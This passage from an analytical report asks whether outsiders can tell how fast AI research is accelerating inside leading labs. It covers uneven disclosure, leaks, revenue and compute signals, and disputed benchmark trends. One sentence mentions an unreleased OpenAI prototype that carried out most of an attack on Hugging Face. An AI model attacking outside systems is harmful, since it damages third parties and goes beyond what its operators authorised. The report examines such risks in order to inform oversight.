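Chan and colleagues call the coverage of indicators that companies track voluntarily "incomplete and uneven". By November 2026 the public had an independent estimate of how much research had accelerated at Anthropic, but none for Google, Meta or xAI. Anthropic could look like the only company whose research had sped up, even if the others had sped up just as much.

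Uneven disclosure also distorts judgements of danger. If two companies each had 20 serious incidents, and one disclosed 12 while the other disclosed two, the more open company would look six times as dangerous. This exaggerates the differences between companies and leads people to underestimate the quieter ones. It also makes the industry as a whole look safer than it is, and as if it were progressing more slowly, because people tend to count only what they have heard about.

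Readers can correct for some of this by comparing companies only on questions that all of them have answered. On other questions, it is better to assume that a company that discloses little resembles its more open competitors, unless there is evidence that it differs. For example, METR's result on automated research at Anthropic would be a reason to suspect some acceleration at OpenAI and Google too, though only a moderately strong one, because companies differ in staff, chips and methods.

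If the public punishes openness, companies will disclose less. Charnock and colleagues hope instead that companies will compete to be "best in class" once a rival shows more responsible practices. There is some sign of this. After OpenAI published its pretraining scores, Microsoft followed within days. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. But Anthropic had given METR unusually deep access to data on its research, so which company shared more depends on the subject.

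One company's disclosure can also change how outsiders interpret another's silence. Nathan Calvin argued that OpenAI's disclosure of its pretraining scores showed that such scores could not be very commercially sensitive, so Anthropic should release its own. The disclosure weakens trade secrecy as an explanation for silence but does not rule it out, because a company with a better score or an unusual method might have more to lose.

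### The case that a large hidden lead would not last

Many people doubt that the gaps and delays in public evidence hide much, because a company that holds back its best model loses customers to rivals. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers interviewed about future models said that new capabilities would spread because of the need to earn money from them, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting.

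Rivals also catch up quickly. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes a repeating cycle in which one company makes an advance and the others copy it and close the gap. If companies with fewer chips can catch up in months, one laboratory is unlikely to stay years ahead in secret.

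The physical and financial scale of the industry is even harder to hide. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies are investing more, relative to the size of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Outsiders can follow the construction of data centres and estimate how many researchers a company employs from job advertisements and staff profiles. Revenue is further evidence, because customers pay more for models that do more work. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026.

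Many of the details come from leaks. About a month before Astra's launch, The Information reported on what the model was for and how its agents worked together, as relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra*. Sam Altman had already demonstrated Astra to politicians in Washington. FutureSearch later found scores for OpenAI's next models. One scored 0.875 on the BenchCAD 2.0 benchmark, where Astra scored 0.594, and another completed 63.7% of the Ironclad tasks, compared with Astra's 55.0%.

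On this view, the capability gap is usually a few months, and outsiders who look hard can discover most of it. An intelligence explosion could stay secret only if thousands of employees kept quiet, investors accepted lower sales and rivals noticed nothing.

### How well the argument fits 2026

The cases support the claim that outsiders learn of a powerful model fairly soon. The Mythos leak came after 30 days, and details of Astra emerged before its launch. The cases also offer some support for the claim that the gap between released and unreleased models is small. Counting newer unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from 1.7x to 1.9x, though outsiders knew the lower figure only because Anthropic had published it.

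The cases offer much less evidence that outsiders can learn how large the gap is. The Mythos leak gave outsiders no way to measure the model's advance. FutureSearch had scores on two benchmarks that suggest advances of quite different sizes. Even with those hints, it put the chance of OpenAI releasing a model that met its definition of a step change at only 10% by mid-January 2027 and 25% by mid-June.

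Competition did not force companies to release every model either. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 20 researchers in the interview study who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only four expected public release. These are forecasts from a small sample, but they suggest that people in the field see commercial pressure as weaker for the models that matter most. According to the study, a company could also sell a weaker version and keep the full one, which would satisfy customers and preserve the gap between internal and public models.

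Copying also depends on release. In SemiAnalysis's cycle, a company deploys its model to users at scale, and then competitors work out how the company did it. They have far less to study when a model stays inside the company. For the same reason, Epoch AI's four-month figure measures how far open models trail *public* closed models. If companies hold their models for three months before release, open models trail the best internal ones by about seven months.

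The more basic weakness is that competition limits only the length of the delay, while the gap in ability also depends on the pace of progress. With a three-month delay, the gap is 3.75 points at the normal pace, 11.25 at three times that pace and 37.5 at ten times. The last figure equals two and a half years of normal progress. Outsiders therefore cannot infer a small gap from a short delay unless they already know that research has not accelerated greatly, which is what they are trying to find out.

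Indirect tracking has a similar limit. Outsiders can tell from data centres how many chips a company has, but not whether the chips are serving customers or running AI researchers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so someone watching only the growth of computing power would probably have missed the acceleration. If a company moved many of its chips to research, customers might face higher prices or tighter usage limits, but a surge in demand would have the same effect.

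Outsiders would learn even less from hiring. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match experts at roughly today's running costs, one company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The company could add this labour without advertising any jobs. A fall in hiring could result from automation or from a shortage of money.

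Revenue is also hard to interpret, because total growth can speed up without any company growing faster. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. If one company always grows 3.5-fold a year and the other tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in a year when the faster company starts with 20% of it, and 7.4-fold when it starts with 60%. Revenue also comes from released products, so it responds late to changes inside the companies.

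McCandlish, who has seen the internal data, agrees that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies. He was explaining the value of outside evaluators, whom Anthropic had promised to admit, so he had some reason to stress the difficulty. Still, the evidence from 2026 mostly supports him. A large lead would be hard to keep entirely secret for a year, but an outsider could know it existed and still be badly wrong about its size, its cause and whether it was growing.

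### Opposite conclusions from the same scores

People who expect rapid acceleration and people who doubt it often use the same public data. Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's models can support either view, depending on which model the comparison starts from. The score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.2 for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or 11.6 points a year. This is below the usual 15, so a sceptic could say that progress had slowed. But GPT-5.1, released in November, scored slightly lower than GPT-5. Measured from GPT-5.1, the rise to GPT-5.5 was 19.3 points a year, so someone who expects acceleration could say that progress had sped up.

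Fitting a line through all the data reduces the influence of any single model, but it does not settle where the pace changed. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 warns that the result depends on the chosen regression and that a fitted trend can hide breaks in either direction. scaling01 sees one clear break in about five years, when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and perhaps another in November 2025, when AI agents began to improve rapidly. Whether readers accept the second break determines whether they see two different speeds or one line with some scatter.

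People who agree that progress has been fast may still disagree about whether that pace will continue. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent growth in time horizons at tenfold a year, but forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly.

The eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output produced a similar split. In July, Kwa of METR estimated that it had more than doubled researchers' productivity, but this was a personal opinion, and METR notes that some colleagues disagreed. One reader replied that when code is easier to produce, a team can test more product ideas but doesn't find good ones more often. If so, most of the extra code went into ideas that failed, and useful output may have risen little.

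Some public judgements rest on personal experience rather than data, which leads many people to underestimate AI capabilities, even those of models that anyone can buy. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argues that progress in 2025 became less visible to ordinary users because chatbots already answered their questions well enough. The largest advances were in coding agents, which most people, including journalists and policymakers, never used. The best time horizon METR had measured rose from 41 minutes to almost three hours in about a year, while much of the public debate was about whether AI had stalled.

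Starting beliefs explain much of the remaining disagreement. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of the fast scenario at 60% and a sceptic puts it at 10%. A company announcement with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would move them to 69% and 14%, slightly further apart than before, so weak evidence of this kind can accumulate in public for months without bringing them together. An independent measurement with a ratio of 9 would move them from the same starting points to 93% and 50%. If a second team using separate data reached the same result, they would nearly agree, at 99% and 90%.
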